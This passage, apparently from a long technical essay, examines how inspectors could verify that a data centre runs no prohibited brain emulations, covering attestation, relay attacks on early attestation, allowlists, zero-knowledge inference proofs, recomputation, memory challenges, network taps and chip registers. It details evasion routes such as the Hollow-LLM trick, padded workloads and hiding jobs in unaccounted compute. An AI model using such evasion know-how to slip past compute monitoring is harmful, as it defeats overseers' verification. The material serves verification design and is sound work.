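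If checks are a minute apart and the tenant knows the schedule, the tenant could break the law by starting an emulation just after one check and stopping it just before the next. The emulated person would have nearly a minute of experience each time. The log of loaded programs makes this harder. The kernel can record each program's hash in a register that software can only add to, so stopping the program does not remove its entry. The inspector recalculates the register's value from the log and compares it with the signed one. This works as long as the kernel records programs accurately, so the monitor examines the kernel too.

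Checks at unpredictable times help with activity that leaves no entry. Spina and colleagues recommend letting an authorised outsider request an extra check at any moment. If a tenant runs a forbidden script for a fraction *f* of the time, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If a script runs 10% of the time, there is about a 1 in 200 chance that 50 checks will all miss it. This assumes that a check can recognise the script while it is running. The request also reaches the virtual machine before the answer leaves, so the inspector should set a deadline too short for the tenant to hide the script first.

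### Evidence from another machine

Suppose the inspector connects to server 40 and receives a valid report with the right nonce. The host controls the site's network, so it could have forwarded the nonce to server 41, which runs approved software, and passed back that server's report. The report would be accurate for server 41 but would not show what server 40 is running.

The usual defence is to tie the report to the connection. In Meta's system the report includes the hash of a public key, and the server must use the matching private key to sign its side of the connection. A forwarded report then fails, because server 40 does not have server 41's private key.

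This defence fails if the private key leaks. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed systems that send the report while the two sides are still setting up the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection. All seven let an attacker make a client accept evidence from a different machine.

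To set up an encrypted connection, two computers can agree on a shared secret using a method called Diffie–Hellman. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a number calculated from it. In a small example, each computer raises 5 to the power of its secret number and sends the remainder after dividing the result by 23.

| | Secret number | Number sent | Secret shared with the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
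| Inspector | 6 | 8 | |
| Approved machine | 15 | 19 | 2 |
| Impostor | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The inspector should receive 19 from the approved machine. An impostor who has the machine's leaked signing key can intercept the connection, send 10 instead and sign it with that key. The impostor also forwards the nonce to the approved machine and passes on its report. The report contains the correct nonce and public key, so the inspector accepts it, but now shares the secret 6 with the impostor.

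If the report had also covered the approved machine's number, 19, the inspector would have noticed that it did not match the 10 that arrived. Sardar and colleagues argue that the evidence has to depend on the secret the two ends share, and urge developers to send the evidence after the connection is complete. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, built a system that attests the number the server sent for the current connection. It holds back the client's data until the check succeeds and works with existing applications.

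The flaw affects real products. Its official severity score is 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed secrets on many websites. In September 2026, Privasys switched to performing attestation after the connection is made. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that Meta's system was still vulnerable, and Meta's October white paper still describes a report that covers the user's number and the server's public key.

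The seriousness of the flaw depends on how easily the key can leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, an attacker would need to tamper physically with the machine. A tenant normally wants to keep the key secret, but one who is hiding a prohibited mind would willingly give it to an accomplice on another server. An inspector should therefore approve only software that creates the key inside the TEE and cannot export it.

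Ordinary network equipment can also break the link between the report and the connection. Many data centres use gateways that decrypt incoming traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The inspector's connection then ends at the gateway, so its key does not match the one in the report. Spina and colleagues recommend equipment that passes the traffic through without decrypting it.

Even a perfectly secure connection does not reveal where the machine is. Gu and colleagues point out that if the client accepts any chip from the right maker, an attacker can use a genuine TEE of their own. Trail of Bits found this problem at WhatsApp. According to heise online, the system did not check whether a chip belonged to Meta, so a compromised AMD processor anywhere could have stood in for one of Meta's. Meta now publishes a list of authorised machines in an outside log.

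Other proposals also identify the machine. The Trusted Computing Group suggests checking hardware serial numbers, and *TEE Anchor* has an organisation vouch for the machines it owns. Neither is enough if the host is a suspect, because the host could supply the serial numbers or own a second site full of approved machines.

The inspector could instead compile a list in person. During a visit, they would disconnect each server from the network, start a known test program on it and send it a nonce through a cable they had brought. The report would have to come from the chip in front of them, so they could record that chip's identity and each accelerator's. From then on, they would accept a report about server 40 only if it came from the chips recorded for that server. The host could still move server 40 to another building, so the inspector would also need to seal the cabinet or come back to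 check.

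## Moving from a known program to the claim that it is not a mind

An inspector who has checked a report and confirmed that it came from the right machine has the hash of a program. Nobody can tell from the hash whether the program is a prohibited mind. Someone has to examine the program and add its hash to a list of either forbidden or approved programs.

### Why a list of forbidden programs fails

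Suppose the police seize an illegal emulation and the inspector puts its hash on a list of forbidden measurements. Another tenant with a copy changes one letter in an error message. The emulation runs as before, but its new hash looks nothing like the one on the list. If the file has eight unused bytes, the tenant can produce 2^64 versions, about 1.8 × 10^19, each with its own hash.

Virus scanners search files for suspicious fragments, but an inspector who has only a measurement cannot, because a hash preserves no fragments of the file. Even with the file, a scanner would struggle to recognize a program that the tenant had compressed or rewritten in another language. A list of prohibited programs would also contain only emulations that somebody had already caught.

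### What Rice's theorem rules out

A better test would examine an unknown program and work out whether it would ever run an emulation. No such test can be right about every program. Suppose a tenant writes a program with two steps:

1. List every possible proof in some system of mathematics, one after another, until one of them proves a chosen statement.
2. Then start a brain emulation.

This program runs the emulation only if the statement has a proof. Anyone with a perfect test for emulations could therefore find out whether a given statement has a proof by putting that statement into step 1 and testing the program. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so the perfect test cannot exist.

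Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It concerns properties of what programs compute, meaning the outputs they give for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem covers only inputs and outputs, whereas an emulation also has to follow the brain's internal update rule. But the two-step program shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever starts an emulation.

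The theorem does not prevent a reviewer from proving that one particular program is harmless, and it allows a test that sometimes returns "don't know". It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a reviewer could run it until a state repeated. But the example site's accelerators hold about 2.3 × 10^16 bits and so have 2^(2.3 × 10^16) possible states, which means that waiting for a repeat could take impractically long. A time limit is more useful, because a reviewer can learn what a program does in its first hour with one known input by running it for an hour and watching.

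Inspectors can therefore avoid the problem by keeping an allowlist of reviewed software and refusing any program that reviewers do not understand. They would turn away many harmless programs, but they would never need a test that works on every program.

### Connecting the reviewed code to the measured program

Reviewers read source code, but the chip measures the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Gloria Z points out that a hash and published source code mean little unless an auditor can verify that the hash came from that source code.

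A reproducible build provides that link. The developer specifies every input to the build, including the compiler, libraries and build scripts, by its exact version and hash. Reviewers then build the program on their own computers. If they all get the same file, bit for bit, they put its hash on the allowlist. Ordinary builds often fail this test because the compiler records the time of day or the name of a folder. According to Gloria Z, full reproducibility is still unusual. Many developers instead use a trusted builder, such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement about how it built the file, but the inspector then has to trust the builder too.

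Identical builds do not help if the compiler inserts hidden code, because all reviewers who use it will get the same corrupted file. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, described such a compiler in 1984. Reviewers can guard against this attack by rebuilding the compiler from its source with an unrelated compiler and comparing the results.

Updates make the list hard to maintain. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) note in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that users may install any subset of a program's patches in any order. Twenty independent patches allow 2^20 combinations, more than a million, without counting the order. The inspector could accept only complete releases from the developer, but each would still need a review. During that review, an honest tenant might have to keep running a version with a known security hole. A dishonest tenant could use the hole to load unapproved code into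 an approved program, so the inspector must also be able to remove versions from the list quickly.

The list could also favour large software companies. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble warned that checkers who could not examine every system would accept a few mainstream ones and shut out alternatives such as Linux. Linux has since become standard in data centres, but a small laboratory that wrote its own simulator might still wait a long time for a review.

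### Three requests to join the allowlist

**A language-model server with fixed weights.** The tenant wants to run a server that answers written questions. Reviewers approve its code, and the measured start-up program hashes the weights before loading them. Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme, such as one that does not fix the order of the values, could give two very different models the same hash. Reviewers would also want a minimal operating system with no remote login or tool for installing more software.

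A user could try to submit a brain emulation as text. A server that accepts a million tokens at a time can take in about 4 megabytes, while the roadmap's figure for a brain is 8,000 terabytes, two billion times as much. A language model can work through a small program step by step in its answer, but not one with 10^15 connections. Reviewers could approve the server if it rejects add-on files that change the weights and cannot run code that the model writes, but they would still have to decide whether the language model itself was a mind.

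**A physics simulator that accepts any input.** The tenant's program reads a file describing some objects and calculates how they change over time. Reviewers find nothing in the code about brains, but neurons obey physics too. In the standard model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, a patch of a neuron's membrane behaves like an electrical circuit:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *g*ₖ(*V* − *E*ₖ)

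Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current from outside the patch. Each *g*ₖ is the voltage-dependent conductance of one type of ion channel, and *E*ₖ is the voltage at which that channel's current stops. A general circuit simulator can solve this equation, and in the 1980s neuroscientists were already using one to model neurons.

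A tenant could therefore describe a brain as 10^15 small circuits and submit the description as input. The attestation would still correctly identify the program as the approved simulator, because only the input data would make the run an emulation. Preventing the simulator from modelling electricity would not completely solve the problem. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that idealised billiard balls can perform any logical operation by colliding, although an emulation built from them would be extremely slow.

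A cloud company might ask for approval of a standard virtual machine with Linux and Python, which it rents to tenants who may run anything on it. Reviewers could read every line of the machine's code and find nothing wrong, but a tenant could then log in and install a neuron simulator without changing the launch measurement. Approving the machine therefore amounts to approving every program that fits on it.

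Reviewing the code of a general-purpose machine cannot show which programs it will later run. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine and imitates it. General-purpose computers work on this principle, and so does a Python interpreter, in software. The interpreter can run a neuron simulator by reading it from a file, with no change to the interpreter's own code.

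### Measuring or restricting the input

The simulator could still join the allowlist if the inspector also controlled its inputs, for example by hashing each input file and accepting only files that reviewers have examined. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Gramine, a tool that runs ordinary programs inside Intel SGX enclaves. Gramine includes the hashes of "trusted" files in the enclave's measurement, but it also lets the program open "allowed" files without checking them. A tenant who marked a brain file as "allowed" could load it without changing the measurement.

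Hashing even an enormous file is practical. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) took 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte language model. At that rate, one server would need about 170 days to hash 8,000 terabytes, but the tenant's 125 servers could do it together in a day and a half. Working out what the file represents would probably take much longer.

The other way is to restrict what the program accepts. A weather simulator could take only a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds, of at most one terabyte. A spiking brain would not fit unless the tenant compressed it 8,000-fold. The tenant might send it in thousands of pieces, so the program must also erase its data from each job before starting the next. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each user session a new enclave with blank memory and no permanent storage.

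A size limit works best against copies of existing people. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so if anyone learned to grow a simulated brain from one, the input could be small. The result would be a new person, whom the law against torment would presumably still protect.

These rules would be expensive for an ordinary cloud company, whose customers mostly pay to run whatever they want. If the example site had 200 customers, each with five programs that change every month, it would need 12,000 reviews a year. If each review took 12 weeks, as the audit of WhatsApp's system did, the site would need about 2,800 full-time teams. Even if AI tools cut each review to a day, it would need about 50. Hospitals might also have to show patients' records to reviewers. The burden would be much smaller for a company that sells one fixed service to millions of users, since one review would cover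 them all.

### Proving a property without publishing the code

Many companies would not want to publish their code or give the inspector its hash. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed property-based attestation, in which a chip confirms that its software has some property without identifying the software:

1. A trusted third party examines a piece of software and signs a certificate linking its measurement to the property.
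2. The tenant gives this certificate to the chip.
3. The chip checks the certificate and compares the measurement in it with its own.
4. If they match, the chip signs the name of the property and the inspector's nonce, leaving out the measurement.

Another version works with existing chips. The tenant's software uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that reveals nothing except that a claim is true, to show that its measurement is on a list. The inspector would learn that the tenant was running one of, say, 500 approved programs, but not which one. If reviewers later found a flaw in one of the 500, the inspector could find out whom to warn only by removing that program from the list and seeing whose next proof failed.

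Sadeghi and Stüble would have preferred a chip that could determine the properties itself, but they considered this "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. Their design therefore depends on the third party's judgement. If the property were "not a prohibited mind", the chip would only report that judgement.

Haldar and colleagues wanted the computer to do more of the checking. In their semantic attestation, the chip attests to an interpreter, like the one that runs Java programs, and the interpreter checks the program it is running. The inspector could have the interpreter confirm that the program uses only an approved network interface, or send the interpreter code to analyse the program and its input. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and used it for a peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing project.

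This avoids part of the difficulty behind Rice's theorem. An interpreter can stop a program that exceeds its memory limit without predicting whether it will. But Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that native code, which runs directly on the processor, has too little structure for their kind of analysis. Accelerators run native code, so the interpreter could not analyse most of an emulation's work.

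### Attesting properties of AI models

Laminator, a recent system, applies these ideas to AI by running a short Python script inside an SGX enclave. The script hashes the data and the model, performs a calculation and has the chip sign the hashes together with the result. Duddu and colleagues used it to attest the proportions of different groups in a data set, the data and settings that produced a model, a model's test score, and the model and input that produced a particular output. Their models were classifiers with 12,000 to 15 million parameters.

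Chantasantitam and colleagues extended this to language models of up to eight billion parameters, using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. Training data may be too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from disk in random order, and a hash of the records in sequence would change from run to run. They therefore hash each record separately and multiply the results. If three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order, and the remainder after dividing by 101 is always 4. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime in place of 101. Each record's hash also covers its position in the data set, so the host cannot secretly swap two records. An inspector could use the same method to measure a large input without loading it all at once.

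They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that an attacker who controls the host cannot get false evidence accepted. The proof assumes that the chips work as designed and leaves out physical attacks.

The table shows how much longer each job took than the same job in a TEE without the added measurements, calculated from the published timings.

| Job | Laminator | PAL\*M |
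|---|---|---|
| Statistics of a data set | 0.4% to 2% | 0.02% to 74% |
| Training a model | 0.3% or less | 0.01% to 6% |
| Testing a model | 0.4% or less | 0.1% to 13% |
| One answer | 40% to 3,955% | 84% to 198% |
| A chat of 50 questions | Not tested | 4% to 13% |

The highest figure comes from a tiny classifier that answers in less than a thousandth of a second, while the chip takes about 39 times as long to sign. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the chip attest a key once, then using that key to sign answers in software. By their timings, this would reduce the extra time for one answer to between 17% and 117%.

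Attestable Audits lets an auditor test a secret model with secret questions. The enclave proves which software it has loaded and publishes a fresh encryption key. The model's owner and the auditor each encrypt their files with this key and send them in. The enclave runs the test, then signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Users can later check that their answers come from the model that received this score. The enclave can also attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, much as a reproducible build links a compiled program to its source code.

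Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no accelerators, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary accelerator. The enclave itself accounts for only a factor of 2.2 in this roughly 48-fold difference, and the rest comes from using a main processor instead of an accelerator. The researchers expect a version with confidential accelerators to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary computing.

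An inspector could use this design to test brain data without seeing it. The tenant would not see the test, and so could not disguise the data to pass it. Laminator could also run such a test, because it can attest any property expressible in Python, but nobody has written the test yet.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of which model ran

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show which model produced an answer, without requiring trust in a chip maker. The server first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short number that ties the server to those weights without revealing them. It then sends a proof with each answer. As *zkComposer* (2026) explains, the client can confirm that the answer is the specified model's correct output for the question, while learning nothing about the weights.

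Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a server multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The client picks a random list, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by the second table to get (17, 23), then by the first to get (63, 143). Multiplying the original list by the reported product gives the same result, as it should. If the server had reported 51 instead of 50, the client would have got (63, 145). For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this check needs about 3,000 times fewer multiplications than the full calculation. Proof systems combine related methods with encryption-like techniques that hide the numbers.

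Producing the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token, but one proof can cover a whole finished answer, so it is probably far too high. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method needs only milliseconds, because the server reveals the values and weights along one path through the network instead of proving every step.

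Full proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times equivalent to 15 to 25 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, although its proofs do not yet keep the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that an earlier system, FlashProve, does keep them secret and has handled a 400-billion-parameter model, with proofs taking about 72 times as long as the model needs to process a prompt. If the example site had to prove all its work at that rate, only about 140 of its 10,000 accelerators could answer questions while the rest produced proofs. In September 2026 *Beyond Training* (2026) rated the technique as still needing research and found that none of four vendors offered it.

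The proofs also leave gaps for an inspector. *FlashProve-Next* notes that existing systems prove a simplified version of the model and do not cover hidden prompts or hidden reasoning. It also describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a company commits to a model that looks very large but fills much of it with zeros. The proof is valid because the answers come from the committed weights, but the server can skip most of the arithmetic. The company could then use the spare accelerators for an emulation, and the inspector would have to find it by accounting for the rest of the site.

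### Who decides which programs are minds

Whichever method the inspector uses, reviewers have to decide which programs belong on the allowlist. For a ban on unauthorised copies, they need only check whether a program reproduces a particular person's brain. A ban on torment is harder to apply because they must decide which programs can suffer, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

Integrated information theory implies that an emulation on ordinary chips feels nothing, so a reviewer who accepted it could approve even a simulation of a person screaming, provided it was not an illegal copy. A functionalist, who thinks the right organisation is enough for consciousness, would reject the same program. Under global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it makes information widely available to many specialised processes. A reviewer who accepted this theory might approve a plain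 language-model server but hesitate over an AI agent whose parts all share one memory.

Reviewers would also need to decide how much of a brain a program can simulate before it counts as a prohibited mind. Few people would object to simulating the 16,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, but many would object to simulating all 10^11 neurons in a human brain. No accepted theory gives a number in between at which a simulation becomes someone who can suffer, so any threshold in the rules would be partly arbitrary.

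Attesting that a server ran a test for consciousness would not settle the disagreement. Duddu and colleagues point out that an attestation can prove that a company used a certain privacy method in training, but not that the method was sound. Similarly, a chip could prove that a test for minds ran on the tenant's data and returned "no", but people who rejected the theory behind the test would have no reason to accept the result.

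An inspector could therefore honestly certify, at most, that only approved software ran at the site, and even that requires evidence from every machine there. The inspector should attach the allowlist, the limits on inputs and the reviewers' reasons, so that a court can decide whether the approved software could have included a prohibited mind.

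## Accounting for every machine and every hour

A certificate that only approved software ran at a site means little if it covers only 9,900 of its 10,000 accelerators. The inspector needs completeness, meaning evidence that covers all the computing at the site. Attestation alone does not provide this, because each report describes one virtual machine and the chips attached to it.

Gloria Z describes a simple way to exploit the gap. The host starts an approved confidential virtual machine, which answers all the inspector's requests correctly, then starts a second one on the same server to run a different program. The hardware isolates the two, so the approved machine cannot detect the second, and the inspector has no reason to ask about it.

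The inspector could require every chip in the building to attest, and check that every accelerator on the site's list appears in exactly one report per round. That would leave three gaps. Older accelerators have no signing key, so they cannot attest. Several virtual machines can share a main processor, so a genuine report from one does not show what the rest of the processor is doing. And an undeclared chip in the next room would not be on the list, so nobody would request a report from it.

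*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why absence is much harder to prove than presence. A host can prove that it owns a machine by showing it to the inspector, but to prove that it owns no others, it would have to show the inspector everywhere a machine could be. The problem is easier because computing power is finite. If the inspector can trace 237,600 of the example site's 240,000 daily accelerator-hours to approved work, at most 2,400 remain for anything else.

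*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem into hidden uses of declared machines and machines that the host has not declared. A host with something to hide would choose whichever the inspector watches less closely. It could also do a little of each, so the inspector needs a tighter limit on each than on the total.

### What one per cent of the site could run

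If the inspector accounts for 99% of the example site, the missing 1% can still perform 10^17 operations a second. Gloria Z, who wrote for the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares this with the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's proposed AI treaty. A training run hidden in that 1% would reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100.

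The same 1% could also run emulations. The table shows how many, and how small the missing share would have to be to prevent them.

| Operations a second for one mind | What the missing 1% could run | Missing share that allows one mind in real time | Missing share that allows one hour of experience a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 100 minds in real time | 0.01% | About one part in 90 million |
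| 10^18 | One at a tenth of normal speed | 10% | About 0.001% |
| 10^22 | One at a hundred-thousandth of normal speed | None, as the whole site is too slow | About 11% |

The top row uses Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to do a brain's work. Copying a particular person may take far more. If the estimated amount were enough to copy a person, the inspector would have to account for every accelerator.

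A limit on AI training can still work despite small gaps in the accounting, because a company that secretly performs a tenth of the operations for a new model may end up with nothing useful. But an emulated person could suffer from the first second. The 10^24 operations in the proposed treaty are enough for more than 11 days of experience for someone emulated at the spiking level, or nearly 32 years for a mind that needs only 10^15 operations a second.

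Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only workloads that use thousands of accelerators for several months. A real-time emulation at the spiking level would need about 1,000 accelerators, so it could fall below that scale even if it ran all year.

### Declaring the work and recomputing samples

Most of the proposals start by making the host declare all its work. In Gloria Z's example, each log entry records which model a server used, on what data, at what time, and what output it produced. The entry identifies the model and data by their hashes, which keeps them private. For a weather forecast, the entry could contain hashes of the simulator, the input file and the simulation's state every ten minutes.

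The hashes also stop the host from rewriting the log later. The host can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole day. It sends this hash to the inspector that night, and after that it cannot change an entry without changing the final hash. If the log has a million entries, the host can later prove that a particular entry was among them by supplying about 20 of the intermediate hashes.

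The inspector then picks entries at random and has them recomputed. Baker and colleagues point out that this works for physics simulations as well as AI. The inspector takes two neighbouring saved states, runs the simulator from the earlier one and checks that it reaches the later one. Recomputation therefore suits a ban on minds, where the inspector has to check brain simulators and the scientific programs they might be hidden among.

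Recomputing a job requires the tenant's real data, which the tenant will not want to hand over. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Its computers would check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and release only the verdict.

The example site's accelerators do 1.44 million ten-minute segments of work a day. The formula for surprise checks on a running program also applies here. If 300 random samples all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the entries are false. Recomputing the samples would keep about two accelerators busy for a day. To lower the bound to 0.01%, or one accelerator's work, the inspector would need 30,000 samples and about 200 accelerators for a day.

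An inspector who samples over a longer period needs less of that hardware. At 300 samples a day, the inspector would reach 30,000 in 100 days, so a host that kept falsifying one accelerator's work would probably be caught within a few months. That might be soon enough for a treaty on AI training, but anyone in torment on that accelerator would suffer until the host was caught.

Even a truthfully reported job may fail to match when the inspector repeats it. Accelerators can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the result slightly. For language models, Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random seeds, repeating whole batches of questions and calculating with whole numbers. Many scientific simulators use decimals and amplify small differences, so the inspector might have to require a fixed order of additions, or compare short segments and allow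 some error.

A match still does not prove that the job took all the time declared for it. Baker and colleagues warn that a host could declare the same job several times, or pad the declared program with operations whose results are never used, then skip them in the real run. Either trick would free some hours for an emulation. The inspector can reject duplicates, but padding is harder to detect.

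A matching recomputation also does not show that the work was lawful. A tenant could honestly declare a physics simulation whose input describes a brain, and it would pass every recomputation. A workload under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) could pass too. The log would account for the hours, but the inspector would still need an allowlist and limits on inputs to decide whether the work was legal.

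### Leaving no room in memory

An emulation has to keep its state somewhere, so the inspector can also check the site's memory. In a memory-residency challenge, the inspector demands a quick calculation on data that a machine is supposed to hold, such as a random part of a language model's weights. Gloria Z explains that an accelerator without the data in its own memory could not answer in time. The timing device has to be precise and close to the machine, because a server can read its main memory in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one or two microseconds.

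The inspector can use the same method to show that a machine holds nothing else. They fill its memory with random numbers, which nobody can compress, and ask for samples. If the machine returns them all promptly, it has no space left for an emulation. Filling the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their disks as well takes hours. A half-hour check each day would use about 2% of the host's computing time.

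This could work well against an emulation at the spiking level, which needs 8,000 terabytes by the roadmap's estimate. But approved programs leave some memory free. If each accelerator held a 200-gigabyte model, the site's accelerators alone would have 880 terabytes free. The inspector would have to fill that space too, or find out what was in it.

A host could also pause the emulation, move it to undeclared storage and bring it back after the challenge. The emulated person would not notice the interruption. Moving 8,000 terabytes would be hard to hide, but a mind that fitted on one accelerator could be moved in seconds.

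### Tapping the network

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Baker and colleagues consider taps at two levels. Taps between individual accelerators would capture the most data, but they would have to handle terabytes a second, and engineers would need to redesign the surrounding hardware to fit them. Taps between servers would handle around 100 gigabytes a second. At that rate a one-terabyte disk fills in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples or hashes. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such recordings that a group of accelerators ran the declared program and nothing else.

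Taps also conflict with confidential computing, because they record only ciphertext if the machines encrypt their traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys with analysis chips that the host supervises, or switching off confidential mode during normal work. If the host switched it off, the inspector could read the traffic but would lose the accelerators' attestations.

The host and the inspector can check network traffic without having to trust the same tap. A passive optical splitter, which contains no electronics, can divide the light in a fibre into two identical copies, one for the original destination and one for the inspector's device. That device may send out only hashes. Another splitter gives the host a copy of everything the device sends, so the host can recompute the hashes and check that nothing else is leaving. The host also retransmits the hashes through its own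 equipment to remove any signal hidden in the light, and the inspector's device checks that the host has not altered them.

The host keeps the full recording. If the inspector challenges an hour of it, the host loads that hour into a sealed room, where each side's computers analyse it separately. Only a verdict that both sets of computers reach leaves the room. The two sides need to jointly examine only simple optical parts, and the method could work even if a chip maker were helping the host. Both sides would still need guards and cameras to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps.

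Taps would have a good chance of detecting a large emulation as it arrived. At 100 gigabytes a second, loading 8,000 terabytes through one link would take 22 hours, or about 11 minutes if the tenant used a separate link to each of 125 servers. A mind that fitted into one accelerator's 288 gigabytes would load in three seconds. Once loaded, an emulation living in a simulated world might send nothing out for years.

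*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI, discusses restricting network traffic instead of interpreting it. For example, a group of 128 accelerators could have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to anything else. The group could still run a model that answers written questions, but it could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model.

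This restriction would be even more effective against a large emulation. A tenant using 1,000 accelerators would need eight such groups, each holding about 1,000 terabytes of the brain. If each group's outside link carried 10 megabytes a second, which is ample for text, loading the brain would take about three years. The emulation would then run very slowly, because neurons in different groups would have to exchange signals over the same links. But the limit would also severely slow large weather simulations, and it would do nothing about a mind that fitted inside one group.

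### Comparing power with declared work

Electricity meters are cheap and reveal no private data. Harack and colleagues say that power use can help to expose an undeclared data centre. But detailed readings from the equipment inside a data centre do not reliably show what kind of work it is doing, even when no one is trying to disguise it.

Baker and colleagues therefore use meters mainly to establish how long the accelerators were active. The inspector compares this with the time that the declared work should have taken:

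hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak that a program achieves. It varies from below 1% to around 90%, so the inspector has to estimate how efficient each job could be. Suppose the inspector assumes 40% for all the work at the example site, but the host has secretly improved its programs to reach 44%. The declared work then takes only 91% of the time the inspector expects. The other 9% frees the equivalent of about 900 accelerators, nearly enough for one real-time emulation at the spiking level.

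Ordinary variation can be as large as the share the inspector is looking for. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A site-wide power meter with an error of half a per cent could also miss 50 of the example site's accelerators, which together draw about 7 megawatts. Separate meters on each server would reveal a supposedly idle machine that was working, but they might not detect an emulation that replaced an approved job and drew the same power.

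Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small AI deployments could go undetected within these margins of error. They think chip-based evidence and network taps might be precise enough for smaller workloads. A ban on minds would have to rely on these methods more heavily than an agreement on AI training would.

### Finding the undeclared machines

The inspector can begin by visiting the site. Scher and Thiergart propose counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, which could start immediately if the host allowed it. Harack and colleagues add checks that the building matches its plans and that its equipment is connected as declared. Inspectors would visit often at first. Later they would visit at random times, and also when they had a specific suspicion or the host wanted to replace equipment.

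To find machines elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories can make advanced chips and several small sites can now work together as one large one. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping a register of the chips' owners and locations, and checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies, since each delay limits how far away the chip can be. However, anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake the replies.

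The fewer chips are missing, the more an inspector must sample to detect the loss. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre accelerators in 2023. If 1,000 of these were missing, enough for one emulation at the spiking level, a random check of 300 chips would have a 7% chance of finding that any were missing. The inspector would need to check about 12,000 for a 95% chance.

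A register designed for AI agreements would also leave out many machines that matter here. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting people who own only a few chips, and suggest that tenants could move non-AI work to ordinary processors to avoid complicated checks. Neither exception would be safe under a ban on minds. An emulation could run on ordinary processors if there were enough of them. If 10^15 operations a second were enough for an emulation, someone could run a prohibited mind at home. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so the register might have to include gaming computers.

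Whistleblowing is also less likely when few people know about a project. Baker and colleagues want to encourage whistleblowers because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. But a tenant with a stolen brain scan and a standard simulator might need no accomplices, and the host's staff would see only another confidential virtual machine.

### What inspectors could use now

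The ingredients for most of these measures exist, but the complete inspection systems are still proposals.

| Measure | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared workloads | A limited open-source system for signing records of AI work | Proof that the host has left nothing out |
| Recomputation | Small experiments with AI training | A neutral data centre and trials with other simulations |
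| Memory challenges | Research methods | Timing devices installed near the servers |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, which stock exchanges use to record traffic | Taps that resist tampering by either side, and a way to analyse the recordings |
| Power metering | Ordinary electricity meters | A reliable way to work out operations from power |
| Chip registers and visits | Inspections and sealed cameras, as used in nuclear agreements | Reliable records of chips already sold, and a right to enter |

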